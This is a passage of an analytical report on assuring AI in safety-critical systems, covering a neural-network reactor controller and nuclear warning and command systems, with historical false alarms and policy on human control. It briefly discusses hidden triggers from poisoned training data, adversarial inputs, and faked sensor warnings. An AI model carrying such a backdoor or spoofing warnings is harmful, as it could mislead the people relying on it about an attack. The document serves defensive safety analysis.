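*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the safety case assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for some thirty years. BAE Systems, the contractor, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed over the work. The safety case rated a fire in the relevant part of the aircraft as improbable. The ministry's team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, accepted the work.

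The three organisations had treated the safety case as paperwork to complete, instead of using it to find out whether the system was safe. The same could easily happen with safety cases for AI. An owner can now have a language model write a 300-page case overnight, so length and polish are even weaker evidence of the thought that went into it.

Haddon-Cave proposed calling safety cases "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. He also wanted the people who operate and maintain the equipment to help write them, instead of leaving the work to outside consultants. Nancy Leveson goes further and suggests that the people making the case look for ways in which the system is unsafe, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

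Assurance 2.0, a method from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires the people writing an assurance case to search for doubts that would defeat each claim, record them, and either answer them or accept them openly as remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to self-driving cars. An assessor should be suspicious of a case that has no open doubts on the day of approval. Recording doubts helps only if someone has a reason to find them, so the reactor's owner might pay an outside engineer for each serious doubt that the writers missed.

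### Which changes need new evidence?

Approval covers the plant as it was when approval was given. Freezing the weights keeps the network the same, but staff will still replace sensors, computers and suppliers. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that under EASA's guidance, any change to the platform that runs a network requires an analysis of which evidence the change affects. A safety case makes this analysis easier because it ties each piece of evidence to a claim.

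| Change | Needs new evidence | Can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | The network's tests and proofs, the expected demand rate | The trip's tests |
| New computer or mathematics library | Response times, rounding, a comparison on recorded inputs | The training data |
| New pressure sensor for the network | The scaling of inputs, the size of sensor errors | Proofs about the network alone |
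| New raw material | The hazard analysis, the training data, the fastest pressure rise | Failure rates of the electronics |
| Higher trip limit | The vessel's strength, the trip's tests, the time operators have | Proofs about the network alone |

Retraining counts as a change even when the data stay the same. Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, cites Cambridge research in which reordering the training data alone produced networks that behaved differently.

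CISA advises owners to keep refining their models with new plant data, which counters drift, but ISO/IEC warns that continued learning undermines earlier tests. Both are right, so updates should come in discrete steps. Engineers can train a new version offline, run it in shadow mode and repeat the proofs before they switch over at a planned outage.

An owner who expects to retrain every year could ask the assessor to approve the retraining procedure in advance. Under a similar provision in the EU AI Act for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. For the reactor, the procedure might allow new data from the same plant but not new inputs, a larger network or a different product. It should also specify what happens when the new version fails a check,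 or the engineers may be tempted to adjust the check.

### When to switch the network off

The plant can also change without anyone intending it. For example, scale on the cooling coils can weaken the cooling until the override's 18.2 bar threshold is too high. An approval that depends on the cooling should include a margin and a stop condition. In the simplified reactor, lowering the threshold to 17.9 bar keeps the override working even if cooling falls from 0.3 to 0.2 bar per second. The staff should then measure the cooling every week and switch the network off if the rate drops below 0.2 bar per second. If scale reduces the rate by 0.01 bar per second each month, they have ten months to clean the coils.

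Trips can also trigger a stop condition. At 0.1 demands a year, two or more trips in one year would happen by chance only about once in 200 years. If a plant has two in a year, it should go back to the simple controller until someone has explained them. This rule quickly catches large errors in the assumed demand rate, but smaller ones can go unnoticed for years. Even at a true rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of two or more trips in a given year is only about 9%, so the owner should also look at the total over several years.

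These conditions should be written down before the network goes into service, because after a year of higher output, managers will look for reasons not to count the second trip. The operator on shift should be able to switch the network off without a manager's permission.

Investigators need records to explain a trip. CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any person's or ordinary machine's. Without that separate identity, investigators can't tell whether the AI or an operator changed the feed. The log should also include every time the override acted, because these are near misses and there will be many more of them than trips.

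Operators of plants that use the same network also need to know about each other's failures, since a fault in one copy is in all of them. Under the EU AI Act's 2024 text, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. These rules may not cover near misses, so an owner would do well to include near-miss reporting in the contract with the vendor.

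### Fixed rules or goals?

Prescriptive regulation requires owners to take specific steps, such as testing every decision in the code, while goal-based regulation sets an outcome and requires owners to show that they have achieved it. Britain moved its offshore oil industry towards goal-based regulation after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Operators there must submit a safety case to the regulator.

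Fixed rules are easier to follow and inspect than safety cases. A small waterworks with two engineers can work through a checklist but would struggle to write a good safety case, and an inspector can see at once whether a required relief valve is there. But fixed rules work less well when the technology changes. Almost any neural network would pass a code coverage requirement and none would pass a traceability requirement, so neither requirement separates good networks from bad ones.

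Goal-based rules can accommodate new technology, but they rely heavily on judgement. The owner writes the safety argument and has an interest in its conclusion, and the regulator needs people who understand both neural networks and pressure vessels well enough to find its flaws. Having an independent adviser did not prevent the failure of the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

For the reactor, it makes sense to use both fixed rules and a safety argument. The trip and the relief valve are old technology with well-understood failures, so an inspector can hold them to fixed rules on testing, separation and hardware. The network needs an argument because nobody yet knows which fixed rules would make it safe. If that argument turns out to be wrong, the trip and the relief valve are still there to keep the network's errors from bursting the vessel.

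## Nuclear warning and command systems

Nuclear forces have no equivalent of the reactor's safe shutdown, on which most of its protections depend. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and direct their nuclear weapons. By some estimates, American NC3 contains more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and most of them also serve conventional forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) lists NC3's five functions.

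| Function | What it involves | A possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Watching for launches and tracking forces | Telling warheads from decoys |
| Planning | Preparing options before and during a crisis | Updating lists of targets |
| Decision-making | Advising the president, who alone can order nuclear use | Summarising reports from many sources |
| Force direction | Sending orders to use weapons, or to stop | Routing messages around damaged links |
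| Force management | Training, maintenance and deployment | Predicting equipment failures |

### Always when ordered, never otherwise

Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never requirement, and measures that help meet one half often make the other harder to meet.

Suppose a crew receives orders over two independent radio links. Each link loses 1% of genuine orders and turns noise into a false order once in 10,000 years. If the crew acts on an order from either link, it misses one genuine order in 10,000 but receives a false order about once in 5,000 years. If it waits for both links to agree, false orders become extremely rare, but it misses almost 2% of genuine ones.

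The safe state for a single nuclear weapon is locked and disarmed. The US Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) generally treats a weapon that fails to arm as unreliable rather than unsafe. But if a weapon stays armed after the operator withdraws the command to arm it, that is a safety failure.

This reasoning doesn't extend to the whole system. If the warning computers shut down after a fault, the country's leaders cannot tell whether they are under attack. An enemy who notices might strike during the outage, and the leaders might mistake the outage for the start of an attack. Locking every weapon would prevent an accidental launch, but it would also remove the threat of retaliation meant to deter an enemy.

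Waiting is the closest thing to a safe state, and its safety depends on which weapons would survive a strike. Submarines at sea can retaliate days later, so leaders who rely on them can wait to find out whether an alarm is false. Missiles in fixed silos are easier to destroy, which pressures leaders to launch before the incoming warheads arrive.

### Three false attacks and a lost connection

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) was responsible for warning the United States and Canada of missile attacks. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when senior officers held an emergency conference about a possible threat. In one case, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile. In another, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and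 one seemed to be heading for the United States.

The other three alarms came from NORAD's own computers. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered the live warning system when software that NORAD was using to test its computers somehow reached the live display. The false attack also appeared on screens at the bomber and missile headquarters and at the Pentagon. Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Investigators could not reproduce the failure. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that it would no longer have to test software on the live system.

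In June 1980, a faulty component caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD checked its lines to the command posts by sending them attack warnings in which the number of missiles was normally zero. On 3 June, the component began inserting other numbers, and the messages reported a mass attack. This happened again on 6 June, during testing. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position for take-off. Officers called off the alert because the warning sensors showed nothing unusual.

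A faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused false attack warnings at NORAD, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that lax test procedures were also to blame. The messages used to test the lines looked like attack warnings, so a single fault could turn a test into a false warning. NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added a program that compared each outgoing warning with the data behind it, and gave its own staff a display of what the other command posts were receiving. These conventional measures would be just as useful around an AI system.

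On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought an American attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The system had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket engines.

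Petrov's best argument for doubting the warning was that a real attack would probably begin with more than five missiles. This came from his knowledge of how wars start, which was not in the satellite data. It is a good reason to have a person assess a warning, but the evidence is one officer's decision on one night. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and an enemy could in principle begin with five missiles.

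In October 2010, launch crews at an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour, a failure that concerned the "always" half of the requirement. The launch centres took turns to communicate with the missiles over shared lines. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly seated circuit card in one centre's computer, which sent its signals out of turn and disrupted the others. Five launch centres that share the same lines therefore provide less redundancy than their number suggests. Officials said that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles.

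### How much an alarm proves

An alarm's meaning depends on how likely an attack was in the first place. The inputs below are invented, because nobody has good data for them. Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.001 a year, each type of sensor detects 99% of attacks, and one type raises a false alarm once in 100 years. When that sensor raises an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.01) = 9%

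The sensor is excellent, yet ten out of eleven alarms are false, because attacks are even rarer than false alarms.

A second type of sensor helps enormously if it works differently. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, for example, while radars detect the missiles themselves. If the second type wrongly confirms 1% of the first one's false alarms, the chance of a real attack when both report one is

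(0.001 × 0.99²) / (0.001 × 0.99² + 0.01 × 0.01) = 91%

Now suppose the same AI model interprets the data from both, and its mistakes make false agreement 50% likely.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack | False alarms of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor type | 9% | Once in 100 years |
| Two types, 1% false agreement | 91% | Once in 10,000 years |
| Two types with a shared model, 50% false agreement | 16% | Once in 200 years |

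In the last case, the officers would still see two confirmations on their screens, so they could easily mistake it for the 91% case. In 1979, the simulated attack appeared on screens at several command posts at once, but they all showed the same data, so they counted as one piece of evidence.

A better model does not necessarily make up for the loss of independence. If AI cut the first sensor's false alarms to one in 1,000 years, a single alarm would mean a 50% chance of attack, up from 9%. With the shared model and 50% false agreement, two confirmations would raise that chance to only 66%. The older sensors were a tenth as accurate but processed their data separately, and two confirmations from them meant a 91% chance of attack.

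Even if an attack is 91% likely to be real, a leader who launches has a one in eleven chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed chance of attack. If a crisis raises that chance tenfold, the probability that a single alarm is real rises from 9% to 50%, and if the true chance is ten times lower than assumed, the probability falls to 1%. People are therefore most inclined to believe an alarm during a crisis, when military activity may also be causing more false alarms. The assumed rate of one false alarm in 100 years is also optimistic, since NORAD's system prompted five emergency conferences in about eight months.

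The 1% figure for false agreement, the chance that the second sensor confirms a false alarm from the first, most needs evidence. To support it at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 independent false alarms from the first sensor without one wrong confirmation from the second. At one false alarm a century, collecting them would take about 30,000 years. Simulations can supply more cases, but only of kinds someone has thought of, so most of the argument has to come from the design: separate sensors, separate software and no shared training data.

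### Locks, codes and two people

US safety criteria limit the chance of accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash. For 4,000 weapons, the lifetime limit adds up to a chance of one in 250,000.

Nobody can test a billion weapon lifetimes, so engineers rely on physical barriers whose behaviour they can analyse. A strong link is a switch that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. If the pattern has 24 pulses, each long or short, a random sequence has about a one in 17 million chance of matching it. A weak link is a part that fails early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the heat can defeat the strong link.

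Permissive action links are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. They protect mainly against thieves and against crews acting without orders. Under two-person control, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical controls, and each person must know enough to recognise a wrong action by the other.

The Air Force manual separately requires two distinct human affirmations before software can issue the final launch or release signal. One operator may be able to give both, for example by arming a bomb and later releasing it. This rule therefore prevents accidents, while two-person control also guards against a malicious operator.

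All of these measures prevent unauthorised or accidental use, but they do little to stop a launch ordered by mistake. If a false warning convinces the president to order a launch, the codes will be genuine and two people will turn their keys as instructed.

### The Air Force's rules for software

The Air Force manual focuses on critical signals, the messages that arm, launch or release a weapon or make it safe again. Software may send such a signal only after a person has acted. A single action must be enough to withdraw the signal at any point before the irreversible launch or release. The command to make a weapon safe takes priority over every other message.

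Programmers must choose bit patterns so different that two flipped bits cannot turn one valid command into another. If a computer stored "safe" as 0 and "armed" as 1, one flipped bit would arm the weapon. The software must not contain the signal that unlocks the strong link in a directly usable form, and may assemble it only after an operator acts. The manual also suggests a small separate device that disarms everything if the main processor's heartbeat stops, much as the reactor's PLC cuts the feed when network communication stops.

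For the most critical software, the Air Force can require a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. A separate organisation, with its own management and funding, examines the source code for sabotage as well as mistakes. It must show that the software does what it is authorised to do "and nothing else". The developers may not see the organisation's methods, and may not hire its former staff for at least three years. At the end, the analysts should compile the program themselves and compare it with the delivered version bit by bit.

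Much of this manual dates from 2020, with changes in 2022. *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* (Segura) describes a 2025 meeting where more than 80 specialists worked on a new version, partly to keep up with new technology and cyber requirements.

### Which rules could a neural network meet?

The manual counts data files and outside parameters as software if they affect what the weapon system does. A neural network's weights would therefore have to meet the same rules as the code that runs them.

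| Requirement | Could a small, frozen network meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software cannot change its own instructions | Yes, if it does not learn in service |
| The same input always gives the same result | Yes, with no randomness and fixed hardware |
| No unused code, preferably shown by running every statement | Yes, but passing says little about the network |
| Developers trace each safety requirement down to individual functions | Only for the code around the weights |
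| Analysts can easily understand and audit the source | Not for the weights |
| The software performs authorised actions and nothing else | Only for properties that someone can specify and prove |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy because it means ruling out a hidden trigger from poisoned training data. A proof might rule one out for a network with three inputs, but not for a large network that interprets satellite images. Under the present rules, a learned component therefore could not realistically be used with critical signals. AI-written code might be acceptable, since the manual allows automatically generated code if people can read it and it passes the same checks.

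The manual covers only software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon, which leaves out missile warning. It also exempts aircraft mission-planning software, on the grounds that an operator shows human intent by entering the target. If an AI planning tool suggested the target and a tired officer copied it across, the formal requirement would still be met. The strictest rules therefore apply to the software closest to the weapon, rather than to warning and advice, where AI is most likely to be used.

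### Replacing isolated equipment

Until 2019, part of the US nuclear command network used eight-inch floppy disks. Equipment that old is hard to maintain, but it has few outside connections and runs little software that a modern attacker would know. Its replacements are faster and easier to repair, but they also bring network links, commercial components and software updates.

Installing those updates is even harder in NC3 than in a plant, where the reactor has a planned outage once a year. Saltini and colleagues point out that NC3 has to be modernised with no downtime. Engineers therefore have to run the old and new systems side by side, with temporary connections between them.

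An intruder can do serious damage without launching anything. Blocking an order violates the "always" half of the requirement, and a fake warning could lead staff to violate the "never" half. If an attacker can make both types of sensor report the same fake missiles, the second type adds no evidence, and the chance that a warning reflects a real attack falls from 91% back to 9%. More frequent alarms would lower it further. Staff who merely suspect an intruder may also stop trusting true warnings.

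Equipment shared by conventional and nuclear forces adds another danger. If a country breaks into a shared communications network to disrupt conventional forces in a regional war, the victim could mistake the intrusion for the first step of a nuclear attack.

The risks also differ between countries. Saltini and colleagues describe China's system as simpler than the American and Russian ones, with less old hardware, so China can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan concentrate control in a few centres near their political leaders. They have fewer sites to defend, but losing one would matter more.

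The Air Force rules for weapon software address several of these attacks. Computers may run only programs they can verify as trusted, and software that travels outside the weapon system's control needs encryption, a digital signature or similar protection. Developers must obtain compilers in a way that prevents tampering, for example through "blind buys", in which the seller cannot tell that the compiler will help build a nuclear weapon system. A coding assistant hosted by an outside company would defeat the purpose of a blind buy, because the company's computers would receive the code.

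Department of Defense policy is to make no decision about safety, security or control without considering its effect on the other two. For example, a patch could close a security hole in a warning computer but delay its messages by a minute.

### What AI does now

Public evidence shows AI being used in supporting roles. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile warning systems use fixed rules to identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to people for confirmation. They describe the AI in current systems as narrow and used for tasks such as predicting equipment failures, finding anomalies and training operators.

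Pathfinder, a newer system, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD. Operators used to see these data in separate systems, and NORAD says the combined picture helps them assess threats faster. That is plausible, but combining the data also introduces shared processing that can make two sensors agree falsely. Operators need to be able to open the separate feeds when the combined picture shows an attack.

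Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of the newest AI is already under way. They cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the US nuclear weapons laboratories test their models. This is weak evidence about command systems, since the laboratories design and maintain weapons and were using or testing the models for research and risk assessment. The military's stated intentions are better evidence. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly.

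### Promises of human control

In the same testimony, Strategic Command promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Because it covers "informing", the promise extends to warnings and advice. But a person who sees only information the AI has already combined has little to check it against, despite being formally in the loop.

American law is less specific. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 sets out a policy but no test that a system has to pass. It states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. Those safeguards include checking that orders are genuine and requiring human action to carry out the president's decisions. The section's official title, given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA,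 Section 1638*, describes it as a "sense of Congress".

A Senate committee went further in June 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft of the next defence act would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not include the ban on AI choosing targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. Her bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), also lists NC3 among the uses that the Pentagon could designate as high-consequence. Before deploying a designated application, the Pentagon would need realistic tests, a record of known failure modes, fallback procedures and a senior official's written approval.

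These conditions would arguably do more for safety than the ban. Hardly anyone proposes to let AI order a launch, so the ban would change little in practice, although it would bind future governments. AI that shapes what the president believes is the harder problem, and testing requirements at least apply to it.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked that position to the policy Congress was then adopting. Two years later, Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed humans should always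 be involved in military decisions that use AI.

The 2026 understanding covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but its term "involved" is weaker than the 2024 statement's "control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 statement is more useful for nuclear weapons because it specifies the decision that a person has to make.

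In 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in committing to human control over nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner report that most nuclear-armed states have policies requiring human judgement, but there may be exceptions, and the requirement can mean very different things. In India and Pakistan, for instance, it means control by a group, because a council led by the prime minister oversees nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack killed its leaders. Former officers say its sensors would look for nuclear explosions and lost communications, and a small crew in a bunker could then order a launch. Such a system could satisfy a promise of human control, even though the crew would know little beyond the sensor data.

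No country lets its rivals inspect its command software, so outsiders cannot verify any of these promises. An officer or engineer inside the country can still cite them against a proposal to remove a person from the process.

### Better warnings and more time

AI could help warning centres because they receive more satellite and radar data than people can examine in a few minutes, and a model can compare all of it at once. The model might detect a faint launch that a fixed rule would miss. It might also improve safety by reducing false alarms, for example by identifying an apparent missile as a falling rocket body.

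Faster detection and assessment could help too. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If it takes 8 minutes to detect and assess the launch, 4 to reach the president and 8 to carry out an order before impact, the president has 10 minutes to decide. An AI system that halved the time for detection and assessment would raise that to 14. In June 1980, officers ended the alert by checking the sensors, and a system that did this within seconds might stop such an alert before any aircraft moved.

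Keeping old systems also carries risks. People made mistakes in 1979 and 1980 with systems that had no neural networks, and worn-out equipment fails in its own ways. A system with AI should be compared with the existing one, since no perfect system is available.

### Too few attacks to learn from

The main objection to using AI for missile warning is that no country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so a model has to learn what one looks like from simulations. This matters much more for judging whether five signals mean an attack, an exercise or a fault than for recognising individual launches. Countries launch hundreds of rockets into space every year and also test missiles, so developers have many real engine flames to train on.

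Past false alarms have limited use as training data because their causes differed so much. Before 1983, a model could have been trained on false alarms caused by a falling rocket body, simulated data and a broken chip, but not on one caused by sunlight on clouds, which triggered that year's false alarm. GAO concluded in 1981 that no system can cover every exception. A learned model may well generalise better than a fixed rule, but nobody can measure how well it handles causes that have not yet occurred.

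An enemy can also produce unfamiliar inputs on purpose. Decoys and false radar signals were used long before AI, but if the system uses a learned model, an enemy can also fake or hide an attack with adversarial inputs.

Faster AI assessments may not give the president more time to decide. If an assessment takes 4 minutes less but commanders come to expect an answer 4 minutes earlier, the president gains no time. Two rivals that both speed up their systems may each fear that the other will act first. Faster assessment also leaves less opportunity for doubt, and people are prone to trust automated advice, as the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo showed.

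It seems reasonable to use AI to help one type of sensor recognise launches, provided that a separate sensor has its own processing and officers can see the raw data. The model has real data to learn from, and the separate sensor can check it. A model that combines all the inputs into a single judgement that an attack is under way has hardly any real examples to learn from and removes the independent check. It would probably save a few minutes, which does not justify a false confirmation every 200 years instead of every 10,000.

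### Fail-safe reviews

Countries can examine their own systems without a treaty. In a fail-safe review, a government has independent experts look for ways an accident, a false warning or an intruder could lead to nuclear use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, has urged every nuclear-armed state to hold its own review.

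Such reviews let governments keep their secrets from rivals, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the reviewers were thorough or whether anyone fixed the problems they found. Reviewers who depend on the organisation they are examining may go easy on it, as the Nimrod's advisers did. The separation the Air Force requires for its most critical software, with different managers, funding and staff, would be a good model for the whole warning system.

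Reviewers could also test the number that the warning calculation depends on. They would feed matching false data into copies of the satellite and radar systems, isolated from the live network, and count how often both reported an attack. If both did so in 10 of the first 20 trials, the country would know that its second sensor added very little confirmation.
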